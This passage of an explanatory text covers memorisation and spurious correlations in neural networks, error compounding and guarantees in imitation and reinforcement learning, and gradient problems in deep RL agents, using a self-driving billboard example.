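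The images with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a photograph labelled "sunflower" that also shows a bee. Larger networks learned the common patterns better, so they were less likely to guess an odd label without training on that image, but they could still memorise it.

Storing these labels is not always necessary for good performance. In distillation, a small network trains on a large network's class probabilities instead of the original labels. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a 110-layer network into smaller ones, which memorised less and were more accurate on new images than without distillation. For a 32-layer network, 97 per cent of the images with reduced memorisation were ones whose memorisation scores rose with model size. So the benefit that Feldman and Zhang measured from memorising rare examples does not extend to every example a network memorises.

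### A mark that appears in one image

A score for whole images doesn't show which part of an image the network has stored, which matters a great deal in the billboard example. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, tested whether a network would retain a mark that appeared in a single training image. They placed a 5-by-5-pixel letter A in the top left corner of one image and trained the network on the whole dataset, stopping before it began to overfit on average. Then they put the same letter on other images of that class and compared the network's confidence with its confidence when the patch held random pixels.

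They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen images in each of two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the five strongest cases from each, the letter raised the average probability of the marked image's class by 4 to 6 points, for example from 0.44 to 0.50. For some images, the letter did not raise the probability or even lowered it. The outcome also varied with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. A single mark can thus influence a network's answers, but even the largest of these shifts would seldom change a decision on its own.

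Stopping even earlier did not prevent the effect, because it began early in training. This seems to conflict with the finding that networks learn shared patterns first. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that the mark is easy to learn because it appears in only one image and so separates that image from the rest. In one network, they found a unit just before the output layer that responded to the letter but not to random patches.

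Dropout, data augmentation and batch normalisation (a method of rescaling the signals inside a network) did not prevent the effect either. Hartley and Tsaftaris conclude that regularisation even makes it more likely. With augmentation, their average score for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.018 to 0.13, perhaps because each pass through the data supplied a new version of the marked image. But they averaged only the positive scores, excluding images whose marks the network had not retained, so the figures can't show that the overall risk went up.

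Hartley and Tsaftaris's results also fit poorly with Bombari and Mondelli's formula, which implies that networks store irrelevant detail mainly from surprising images. They estimated how strongly each image affected the network's answer on that same image, an effect that should be large for surprising images. This estimate was only weakly related to retention of the mark for handwritten digits (a correlation of 0.43), and not at all for the other two datasets. The mark itself may make an ordinary image unusual. Adding it to the digit with the smallest estimated effect raised that effect to the level of the previous largest.

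### When a larger model relies more on a shortcut

A cue that accompanies the right answer in most training images can help a network fit more of its data than a mark in a single image can. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied two datasets with such cues. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other colours, and few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with most waterbirds shown against water and most landbirds against land.

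The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and recorded the error of the worst-performing group. During training, they weighted images from smaller groups more heavily so that each group had the same total weight.

On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent. This error rose above 60 per cent in networks large enough to fit every training image, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, and the best model with zero training error had 42.4 per cent. The large models classified the blond men and the waterbirds on land correctly in training but often misclassified new ones. Without the extra weight for small groups, however, worst-group error was high at every size, so larger models are worse only than small models whose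 training already corrects for the imbalance.

Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data to vary the cues separately. The spurious cue agreed with the label in 90 per cent of their 3,000 examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for very large models. When they replaced the spurious cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones on the worst group too. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the data had both a strong spurious cue and a large majority group.

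### Why the shortcut can be the cheaper fit

Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the fit that memorises the fewest examples. In a set of 1,000 driving frames labelled "brake" or "don't brake", for example, the presence or absence of a billboard might predict the right label in 900. Crossing traffic is the real reason for braking, but parked vans and glare make it hard to detect, so it predicts the right label in only 850. To fit every frame, a network that relies on the billboard must memorise the other 100, compared with 150 for a network that relies on the traffic.

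For a linear model, this penalty can be the squared norm of the weights. Each cue is +1 when it indicates braking and −1 when it doesn't, and the output must be at least +1 on braking frames and at most −1 on the others. Each frame also contains irrelevant detail that no other frame shares, with a squared length of 100. The model can use this detail to correct its output on that frame without affecting any other.

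With a weight of 1 on the billboard, the output is right for 900 frames and off by 2 for the remaining 100. Correcting each of those 100 frames adds 2²/100 = 0.04 to the squared norm.

Billboard only: 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5.

Traffic only: 1 + 150 × 0.04 = 7.

The fit with the smallest squared norm uses both cues. If the cues fail independently, its weights are about 0.54 on the billboard and 0.36 on the traffic, and its squared norm is about 3.1. When the cues disagree on a new frame, the output follows the billboard, so the car does not respond to visible crossing traffic wherever there is no billboard.

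A model too small to memorise frames will make some errors. If the 100 exceptions are weighted to count as much in total as the other 900 frames, relying on the billboard gives a weighted error of 50 per cent, because the billboard is wrong on every exception. Relying on the traffic gives about 15 per cent, so the small model uses the traffic. In a large linear model, the extra weight has no effect on the final fit, because the model gets every frame right and there are no errors for the weight to multiply.

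Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If a fit uses only the spurious cue, its squared norm grows with the number of exceptions; if it uses only the true cue, its squared norm grows with the size of the whole training set. The worst-group error is at least two thirds when enough irrelevant detail is available, but can be below a quarter when there is none. The proof requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 out of every 2,001 examples, a far greater imbalance than in the experiments.

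The explanation led them to an odd remedy, discarding most of the data. If the company keeps all 100 exceptions and only 100 of the other 900 frames, the billboard cue is wrong on 100 of the remaining frames and the traffic cue on about 30, so a network that uses the traffic cue has far fewer exceptions to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the small network trained on all of them. Their average errors were nearly the same. Balancing the data this way requires knowing the spurious cue in advance and having the images labelled for it.

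### The loophole

In Sagawa and colleagues' account, a model would rely on a true cue rather than a spurious one if the true cue was always right, because using it would require no memorisation. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show that a model can still rely on the spurious cue if the true one is weak. In their simulation, the true cue always indicated the right class, while the spurious cue did so for 90 per cent of the training examples but was five times as strong. They trained the same kind of model with and without irrelevant detail unique to each example.

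Without the detail, the model first learned the spurious cue, which fitted 90 per cent of the examples. The remaining errors, all on the exceptions, then pushed the weights towards the true cue until the model classified both kinds of example correctly, including new ones. With the detail, training began in the same way, but the model then used the detail to fit the exceptions one by one. Its training error fell to zero, but it still misclassified new exceptions.

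Bayat and colleagues call this a loophole. It follows from the way gradient descent changes weights. In a classifier that outputs probabilities, each example pushes on a cue's weight in proportion to

(1 − probability given to the correct class) × strength of the cue.

If the model gives the correct class of an exception a probability of 0.1, the error in this formula is 0.9. Once the model has memorised the exception and the probability is 0.99, the error is 0.01. The exception then barely pushes the model towards the true cue, even though it is still in the training set.

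They also proved for a linear model that, as the training set grows, predictions on new examples come to follow the spurious cue when there is enough irrelevant detail and the true cue when there is almost none. The proof assumes that the spurious cue is much stronger than the detail. In a test on Waterbirds, the exceptions had higher memorisation scores than the majority, as the account predicts. These scores came from a fast approximation called TRAK rather than from repeated retraining. Lukasik and colleagues found that two other fast substitutes gave misleading distributions of memorisation scores, so this evidence is weaker than the simulation.

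Even with this loophole, memorisation isn't always harmful. Bayat and colleagues also trained models to fit a curve through noisy points, while varying the amount of irrelevant detail in the inputs. With a little detail, the model learned the curve and used the detail only to fit the noise, much as in benign overfitting. With ten times as much, it relied on the detail and only partly learned the curve. With none, it had to bend the curve through every noisy point, and it failed on new points.

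### Two remedies, and whether the true cue was learned anyway

Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), keeps the exceptions influential for longer. It first trains two networks, one on each half of a random split of the data, in a way that encourages them to rely on shortcuts. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it did not train on, where it cannot use memorised answers. While the final network trains, MAT corrects these predicted probabilities for systematic errors and adds their logarithms to the network's outputs.

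Suppose the first two networks give a probability of 0.9 to braking at every billboard. The final network then starts with a probability of 0.9 for the correct label if the human braked, which leaves little error to reduce, and 0.1 if the human drove on. Because the sum already includes the shortcut, the final network can improve mainly by learning something else, such as the traffic cue.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a simpler remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They found that networks trained in the ordinary way often learn the true features as well as the spurious ones, but give the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer. They therefore retrained only that layer, on data in which the spurious cue no longer predicted the label. A later version, Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), instead gives extra weight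 to the examples that the network predicts badly.

Bayat and colleagues compare both approaches with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The figures are accuracies on the worst group. All three methods used group labels to choose the best version of the model but not to train it.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MAT | Last layer retrained (AFR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
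| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 67.9% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments (text) | 69.5% | 74.0% | 68.7% |

The AFR figures come from its original publication, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the large gains on the two image datasets are harder to dismiss. A new last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute. The improvement of nearly 18 points on Waterbirds therefore means that the network already had features for the birds, even though it had been relying on the background. Retraining the last layer also helped a great deal on CelebA, though it left a larger error than MAT did, and it did not help on CivilComments.

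This limits what one can conclude from the loophole but does not refute it. Bayat and colleagues' theorem is about a linear model that receives the true cue ready-made and gives it too little weight, a fault that a new last layer can correct. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment was similar, because it used fixed image features from a network trained on other photographs. These results leave open how often memorisation also stops a deep network from forming the true features in its earlier layers. MAT's success does not settle this question either, since MAT gives more influence to badly predicted examples whether or not a network would have memorised them.

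The company would probably need to retrain the last layer on new recordings of junctions without billboards and billboards without junctions. Feldman and Zhang found that the earlier layers make memorised training images easy to classify, so exceptions from the original training set might leave little error for the retraining to correct.

MAT lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3 to 90.4 per cent, because the background does predict the correct label for most of those images. It was also less reliable when Bayat and colleagues had no group labels, even for choosing the best version of the model. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA still rose from 54.3 to 89.9 per cent, but on CivilComments it rose only from 67.2 to 68.1 per cent.

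## What can be proved about a policy in situations it has not met

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total penalty for an imitating policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the drive's length.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the drive

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). The expert always takes the same action in the same situation. In situations from the expert's recordings, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε.

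Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the expert, so the recordings are a fair guide to its behaviour. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive is at most Tε, the sum of the chances at each step. After a mistake, the recordings no longer reveal how the policy will behave, and up to T steps may cost 1 each. Therefore

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = εT².

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, at most one drive in ten contains a mistake, but the bound on the average extra cost is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

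Whether the cost gets that high depends on when the mistakes happen. If they all fall on the first step, a tenth of the drives go wrong from the start, and the average extra cost can reach the full 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers the case where a mistake is equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and adds T − t + 1 to the cost. Multiplying the two and summing over the 1,000 steps gives an average of about 48.

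### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Pomerleau shifted camera images in software to give ALVINN the examples of recovery it lacked. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a more general method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and a policy trains on the recordings. Then the policy drives, while the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy gets into. These examples are added to the dataset, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats.

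In the analysis of DAgger, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. A second quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine handing the drive from the expert to the policy one step at a time. Each extra step adds at most u times the chance of a wrong action, so over the whole drive

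extra cost ≤ uTε.

With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 100. A small u requires mistakes to be recoverable. If the expert can bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, in which case the bound is 100 again.

The comparison also uses the same ε for both methods, although a policy that must cope with its own mistakes has more to learn and may have a higher error rate. The full theorem for DAgger adds a constant to the extra cost and requires more cycles as uT grows. The 0.1 therefore illustrates the slower growth but is not a forecast.

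Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. A human expert steered, and each lap supplied about 1,000 images. They found that recording more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 cycles of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. The controller was a linear model with about 1,400 weights, too few to memorise more than a lap or two, so memorisation can't explain the falls. In a Super Mario game, controllers trained by ordinary imitation got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

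### When longer drives do less harm

The bound εT² assumes a given error rate and does not account for how much data it took to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore worked out how the extra cost depends on the number of demonstrations, n. They analysed behavioural cloning with the log loss, a common training penalty equal to the logarithm of 1/(the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action). If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

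extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest possible total cost of a drive, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. If the maximum cost per step is 1, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof counts drives that contain a mistake, not individual mistakes. The policy and the expert meet the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. Training with the log loss limits this chance to a level that depends on n but not on T. In the numerical example the chance is 0.1. Doubling the length of the drives raises the bound from 100 to 400 if the error rate per step stays the same, but only to 200 if the chance of a mistake per drive stays the same.

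This result holds only when the policy uses the same weights at every step, as most neural networks do, and one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. Under these conditions, for some sets of policies, even a method that can query the expert, such as DAgger, cannot improve on the linear growth. Foster and colleagues say such methods may still help in practice, such as when no available policy matches the expert.

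Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and for such experts the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². The bound also weakens as the network grows. By a crude count, a million weights of 32 bits each give log|Π| ≈ 22 million, so the bound is useless unless n is larger than that. Finer measures than a plain count can lower this figure, but the same difficulty makes capacity-based guarantees uninformative for large classifiers.

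In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse, relative to the maximum reward, when the task was longer.

### When small steering errors grow exponentially

A bound based on the chance that a policy's action differs from the expert's is useless when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, because the policy may never match the expert exactly. If the expert steers 2 degrees and the policy steers 2.01, that counts as a mismatch, though the difference hardly matters. The bound should depend on the size of the errors instead.

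*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with T. For example, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 1 per cent per step reaches about 14 centimetres after 500 steps and about 21 metres after 1,000. The result holds even for systems in which the effect of a disturbance quickly dies away by itself, and it applies to every training method that uses only the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

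The proof uses two possible systems, like two cars that respond differently to the steering wheel. Each has its own expert, who keeps that car steady but would make the other unstable. There are too few recordings to show which car the policy will drive. Leaving the wheel alone would keep either car steady but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two cars unstable, and in that car the policy's small errors multiply.

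Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. Ordinary behavioural cloning drifted increasingly far from the expert's path, and in the long run taking no action worked better than any of the learned policies. Policies built on diffusion models drifted less. They improved further when they carried out four or eight actions before each new observation, a technique called action chunking. Another remedy is to record an expert whose path varies enough to cover the surrounding situations. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method can succeed in the worst case with expert recordings alone. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies chunking and more varied data because changing the training method alone cannot solve the problem.

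These are worst cases. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its imitators showed no such growth. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on low error on the recordings, but it does not show how often real robots or cars encounter such conditions.

### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one elsewhere

A policy that makes no mistakes in its training environments may still be a poor choice for new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. RL favours reading the map because the robot can learn every map in the training zoos, so this always works there. If the robot reads only 80 per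 cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would succeed 15 percentage points more often in new zoos.

The map shows where the otters are, so the zoo hides nothing from the robot. But after training on a limited number of zoos, the robot can't know which of several ways of reading a new map is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. The best policy for new environments maximises

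expected return = sum over possible environments M of P(M given the training data) × return in M.

The resulting problem is called an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that the agent's limited knowledge causes this partial observability.

A guessing game shows how this changes the best policy. An agent looks at a photograph of a shoe and guesses the type of shoe. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess, and the game ends after a right answer or ten guesses. Suppose the training data leave three possible types for the shoe in a new photograph.

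| Policy | Sneaker (probability 0.6) | Sandal (0.3) | Boot (0.1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "sneaker" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Guess "sneaker", then "sandal", then "boot" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the agent knew the right answer, it would do best to give that answer every time. Because it doesn't know, it should change its guess after a mistake. Training gives it no reason to learn to do this, since an agent that knows the labels of all the training photographs never needs a second guess.

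Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar game with photographs of clothing. An agent trained by a standard deep RL method repeated its wrong guesses on new photographs. Variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the remaining labels in order, did better on new photographs, although all three agents had the same training score. An agent that varies its actions is less likely to repeat the same mistake until the game ends, which may also help explain why Keshari's agents did much better in the game miner when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one.

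A car at an unfamiliar junction could likewise slow down and edge forward for a better view. If the policy has memorised every training junction, doing this during training only wastes time, so more training on the same junctions would not teach it to be careful at new ones. The theory does not provide an easy remedy, because computing the best policy is impractical in all but the simplest problems, and the result depends on the probabilities assigned to environments before training.

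### Bounds on performance in new environments

In RL, the policy affects which episodes it trains on, so the standard theory for classifiers does not apply directly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* by drawing all the random numbers for an episode in advance. The policy and these numbers then determine everything that happens in the episode. Since the policy has no influence on the numbers, each set can serve as a training example in the standard theory. Problems that allow this are called reparameterizable.

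Their bound on the generalisation gap adds up the richness of the set of policies, the error from having only n training episodes, and the effects of any change in the starting state or in the system's dynamics. It requires smoothness, meaning that small changes in a state or action have only limited effects. The key quantity is

ν = (effect of the state on the next state) + (effect of the action on the next state) × (effect of the state on the action),

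where each effect is the largest possible change per unit of change in its cause. If later rewards count in full, a change of size d in the starting state can change the return by at most a constant times

d × (1 + ν + ν² + … + νᵀ).

For ν = 0.9, the sum in brackets never exceeds 10. For ν = 1.1 and T = 100, it is about 150,000, so the guarantee is useful only for extremely small changes.

In a simple simulated system with 128 training episodes, Wang and colleagues found that the generalisation gap rose from 0.204 for a policy with 65,600 weights to 0.418 for one with 1.1 million. The gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when they changed the starting state by 1 to 1,000 units, but rose from 11 to 73,300 when they changed the dynamics, which act at every step, by the same amounts. The theoretical bound grows with the square root of the number of weights, and they acknowledge that it does not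 explain why very large networks can generalise. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for driving, where a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, obtained guarantees that are strong enough to be useful. They treat a whole environment, such as one arrangement of obstacles, as a single training example. The cost is the result of running the policy there, for example 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe run. Before training, the designer assigns probabilities P₀ to the possible policies. Training on N environments changes these to P, and the robot picks its policy at random according to P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

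average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(D(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the probabilities. The penalty therefore depends on how much the training data changed the choice of policy, not directly on the number of weights.

In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to avoid 20 to 40 cylinders using 20 distance readings. It had 50 candidate policies, all equally probable at the start, so the divergence could not exceed log 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 training environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is at most 0.08. Using a sharper version of the inequality, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed an average success rate of at least 87.9 per cent. The measured rate in 100,000 new environments was about 91.2 per cent.

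Having few policies to choose from makes this guarantee easier to obtain. For a robot arm that grasped objects using a neural network, the guarantee was 70.6 per cent after training on 2,000 objects. Only the network's last three layers were trained, and the earlier ones came from an existing image classifier. The method can thus cover part of a neural network, but these examples involve far fewer learned weights than a driving network that learns millions.

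### What a test without failures proves

A test on new environments can give a guarantee without any measure of the policy's complexity. Suppose a policy has a failure rate p and goes through N independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A policy with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. After N trials without a failure, one can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence.

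*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular complication. For 20 trials, the rule gives 15 per cent and the exact formula gives 13.9 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) notes that the rule is very accurate when the number of trials is large.

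A thousand drives without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent per drive. Putting it below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such drives, and ruling out much rarer events, such as fatal crashes, takes far more mileage.

The trials must be independent, so a thousand camera frames from one drive do not count as a thousand trials, and neither do a thousand runs through one junction in the same weather. The policy must also stay the same throughout. If engineers correct it after a failure and repeat the test on the same routes, those routes have become part of its training.

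Choosing among many policies causes a similar problem. Suppose a company tests 20 policies, each with a failure rate so high that it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The company should then retest the chosen policy on new routes.

### The source of the new environments

All these guarantees depend on a known link between the training or test conditions and those in use. In their basic form, they assume that both come from the same source. The imitation bounds assume the same vehicle, roads and range of starting conditions. DAgger adds examples of the policy's own mistakes, but only on those roads. PAC-Bayes control and the 3/N rule need environments drawn independently from the distribution the policy will face in use.

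A network that brakes for billboards instead of crossing traffic could complete 3,000 clean drives in a city with a billboard at every junction. This would show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate in that city is below 0.1 per cent, but it could still fail at most of the junctions in the next town. Even within the same city, the bound applies only to the average failure rate across all drives. If one drive in 2,000 involves a horse-drawn cart, a policy that hits every cart but otherwise drives safely has a failure rate of 0.05 per cent, which is within the bound.

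A designer can relax the assumption if they can limit how different the new environments will be. Majumdar and colleagues extended their method to any new distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training one. With 5,000 training environments and a limit of 0.0819, they guaranteed a success rate of 80.3 per cent. In one such distribution, where the obstacles' average radius was 11 centimetres larger, the measured rate was about 91.8 per cent. But the designer must know the limit in advance, and the divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that the training distribution could never produce. The method therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that was trained in a simulator without snow and is then used where snow can fall.

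## Why stacked nonlinear layers make deep reinforcement learning harder

In deep RL, a larger network often does worse than a small one, and a guarantee about new environments is of little use if the policy does badly in training. Extra layers that do not harm an image classifier can stop an agent from learning a game that a smaller network plays well. This happens partly because of how gradients pass through the layers and partly because of how RL sets its training targets.

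### The gradient through twenty layers

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. A weight in the first layer affects the error only through all the later layers. If h₀ is the input to a stack of 20 layers and h₁ to h₂₀ are the layers' outputs, the chain rule of calculus gives

effect of h₀ on the error = (effect of h₂₀ on the error) × (effect of h₁₉ on h₂₀) × … × (effect of h₀ on h₁).

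After the first factor, the product has one factor for each layer. With 20 layers, if each factor is 0.8, their product is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, and the first layer hardly learns. If each is 1.2, their product is about 38, and a step size that suits the last layer is far too large for the first. Engineers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

In a real network, each factor is a matrix, which can shrink some patterns more than others. Suppose every layer passes one pattern unchanged and halves another. After 20 layers, the second pattern has about a millionth of its original strength. Larger steps don't correct the imbalance, because they enlarge both patterns equally.

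The choice of nonlinear function also affects training. A ReLU that outputs zero has a slope of zero, so no gradient passes through it. If it outputs zero for every training example, its weights stop changing.

Width has a separate effect on variance. A unit that sums 2,048 independent inputs has four times the variance of one that sums 512, unless its weights are smaller. Designers choose starting weights that offset this and keep the factors near 1, but the factors can drift as training changes the weights.

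### Targets that move with the network

In imitation learning, the recorded action is a fixed target. Many RL methods instead train a network Q to estimate the return from taking action a in situation s, with the target

r + γQ(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The target is bootstrapped, since it includes the network's own current prediction. Bootstrapping lets the network learn from every step without waiting for the drive to end, but each update also changes the targets.

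Training can diverge even in a network with a single weight w. Suppose the network predicts a return of w in one situation and 2w in the next, while all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. With γ = 0.99, the target for the first situation is 1.98w. An update that closes a tenth of the gap multiplies w by 1.098, which also raises the target. After 50 such updates, w is more than 100 times its original size. Training on the second situation would pull w back towards zero, so this growth occurs only when that situation is rare in the data.

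Errors also spread from one target to another. If the network overestimates the return at a junction by 10, the target for the step before is too high by 9.9, and 20 steps back the error can still be 8.2. Choosing the action with the highest estimate also biases targets upward. If three actions are each worth 10 and the estimates are 8, 10 and 12, the estimates are right on average, but the target uses 12. Many methods compute targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, which slows changes in the targets but doesn't stop them.

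The training data also change as the policy learns. If a driving policy learns to brake earlier, the data will contain fewer emergency stops and more slow approaches, so the network must keep refitting its estimates to new situations. This requires usable gradients to reach the early layers throughout training.

### Agents that get worse as they grow

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the combination of changing targets and weak gradients explains why large agents fail. They began with image classifiers, where they could change the targets at will. Each network had a fixed image-processing stage followed by fully connected layers, whose number and width they varied to produce networks with 2.4 million to 80 million weights.

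Shallow and deep networks all fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels. The researchers then reshuffled the labels at intervals during training, so each network had to fit new labels starting from weights trained on the old ones. Shallow networks partly recovered after a reshuffle, but deeper ones did not, and gradients weakened as depth and width increased. Lack of capacity can't explain this failure, because Zhang and colleagues had trained networks with fewer than 2 million weights from scratch to fit random labels for the same images.

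The next test used Atari video games and PQN, a method that trains on bootstrapped targets while many copies of a game run in parallel. On two games, shallow networks scored well, but both the scores and the gradients collapsed in deeper networks. The deeper networks also had more dormant units, which output almost nothing for any input, and a lower effective rank in the next-to-last layer. Effective rank counts how many independent patterns a layer's outputs contain, so if 500 units always rise and fall together, the next layer receives only one useful number. Two older methods, DQN and Rainbow, also got worse as their networks grew.

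These measurements show that weak gradients accompany failure, but a network stuck for some other reason could also have weak gradients. Creus Castanyer and colleagues therefore tried to strengthen the gradients directly.

### Shorter paths and better-scaled steps

The first change was to feed the output of the image-processing stage directly into every later layer. This extends the standard residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. With a residual connection, each factor in the gradient is 1 plus the block's effect, so if that effect is 0.01, 20 blocks multiply the gradient by 1.22. The direct connections also give the gradient several routes back to the image-processing stage. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.8, the shortest route multiplies it by 0.8 in total, compared with 0.012 through all 20 layers.

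The second change was to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. The default optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately. Its replacement, Kron, also estimates the curvature of the error, including how weights interact, and divides the gradient by it. Kron can therefore strengthen a weak pattern more than a strong one, which a larger step size can't do.

Either change alone kept deep PQN networks from collapsing on a set of ten games. With both, PQN beat the original on 90 per cent of 57 games, with a median relative improvement of 83 per cent. PPO, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, improved on 84 per cent of games when the researchers added both changes and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread). Its median relative improvement was 31 per cent. The Atari experiments used only three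 random seeds each, but the gains are large and appear across many games.

The researchers also varied how many of a large network's five blocks received a direct connection. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, the average score over ten games rose steadily from 0.25 with one connection to 0.58 with five.

Nine other remedies were then tried one at a time. Weight decay and a penalty on the size of the weights, both standard protections against overfitting, left scores roughly at or below the level of random play. A learning rate 12 times the default worked better, and in Kung Fu Master it scored 1.36, against 0.98 for the combined method. If overfitting had been the main problem, the penalties should have helped more than the higher learning rate did. Weak gradients explain the result better, although other penalty strengths might have worked.

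The role of changing targets is less clear. In the classifier experiment, reshuffling labels was enough to make deep networks fail, and the combined method let them recover quickly. But Creus Castanyer and colleagues also improved many agents in offline RL, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. On the hardest maze for a simulated humanoid, several methods went from mostly failing to near-perfect scores. The recordings don't change with the policy, so weak gradients can do harm even without changing data. But bootstrapped targets still move in offline RL and may account for some of the harm.

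### Removing connections

Removing connections can also make a large network easier to train. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed randomly chosen connections once, before training. They tested SimBa, a network design with layer normalisation and residual connections, on four difficult tasks with simulated robots. Ordinary SimBa networks got worse beyond about 17 million weights. Networks with 109 million weights kept improving as more connections were removed, and earned up to 40 per cent more reward than the full versions. Small networks with 4.5 million weights did badly when many connections were removed.

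A large sparse network also beat a smaller full one with the same number of trainable weights, which suggests that the full networks hadn't simply overfitted because of their greater capacity. Ma and colleagues found that sparse networks kept a higher effective rank, with fewer dormant units and less interference between examples, which occurs when two examples push the same weights in conflicting directions. Creus Castanyer and colleagues got full SimBa networks to improve with size by switching to Kron, so removing connections isn't the only remedy.

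In a second study, *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some of the same researchers (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) separately enlarged an agent's three networks. The encoder learned to predict rewards and the next situation, the critic estimated returns from bootstrapped targets, and the actor chose actions.

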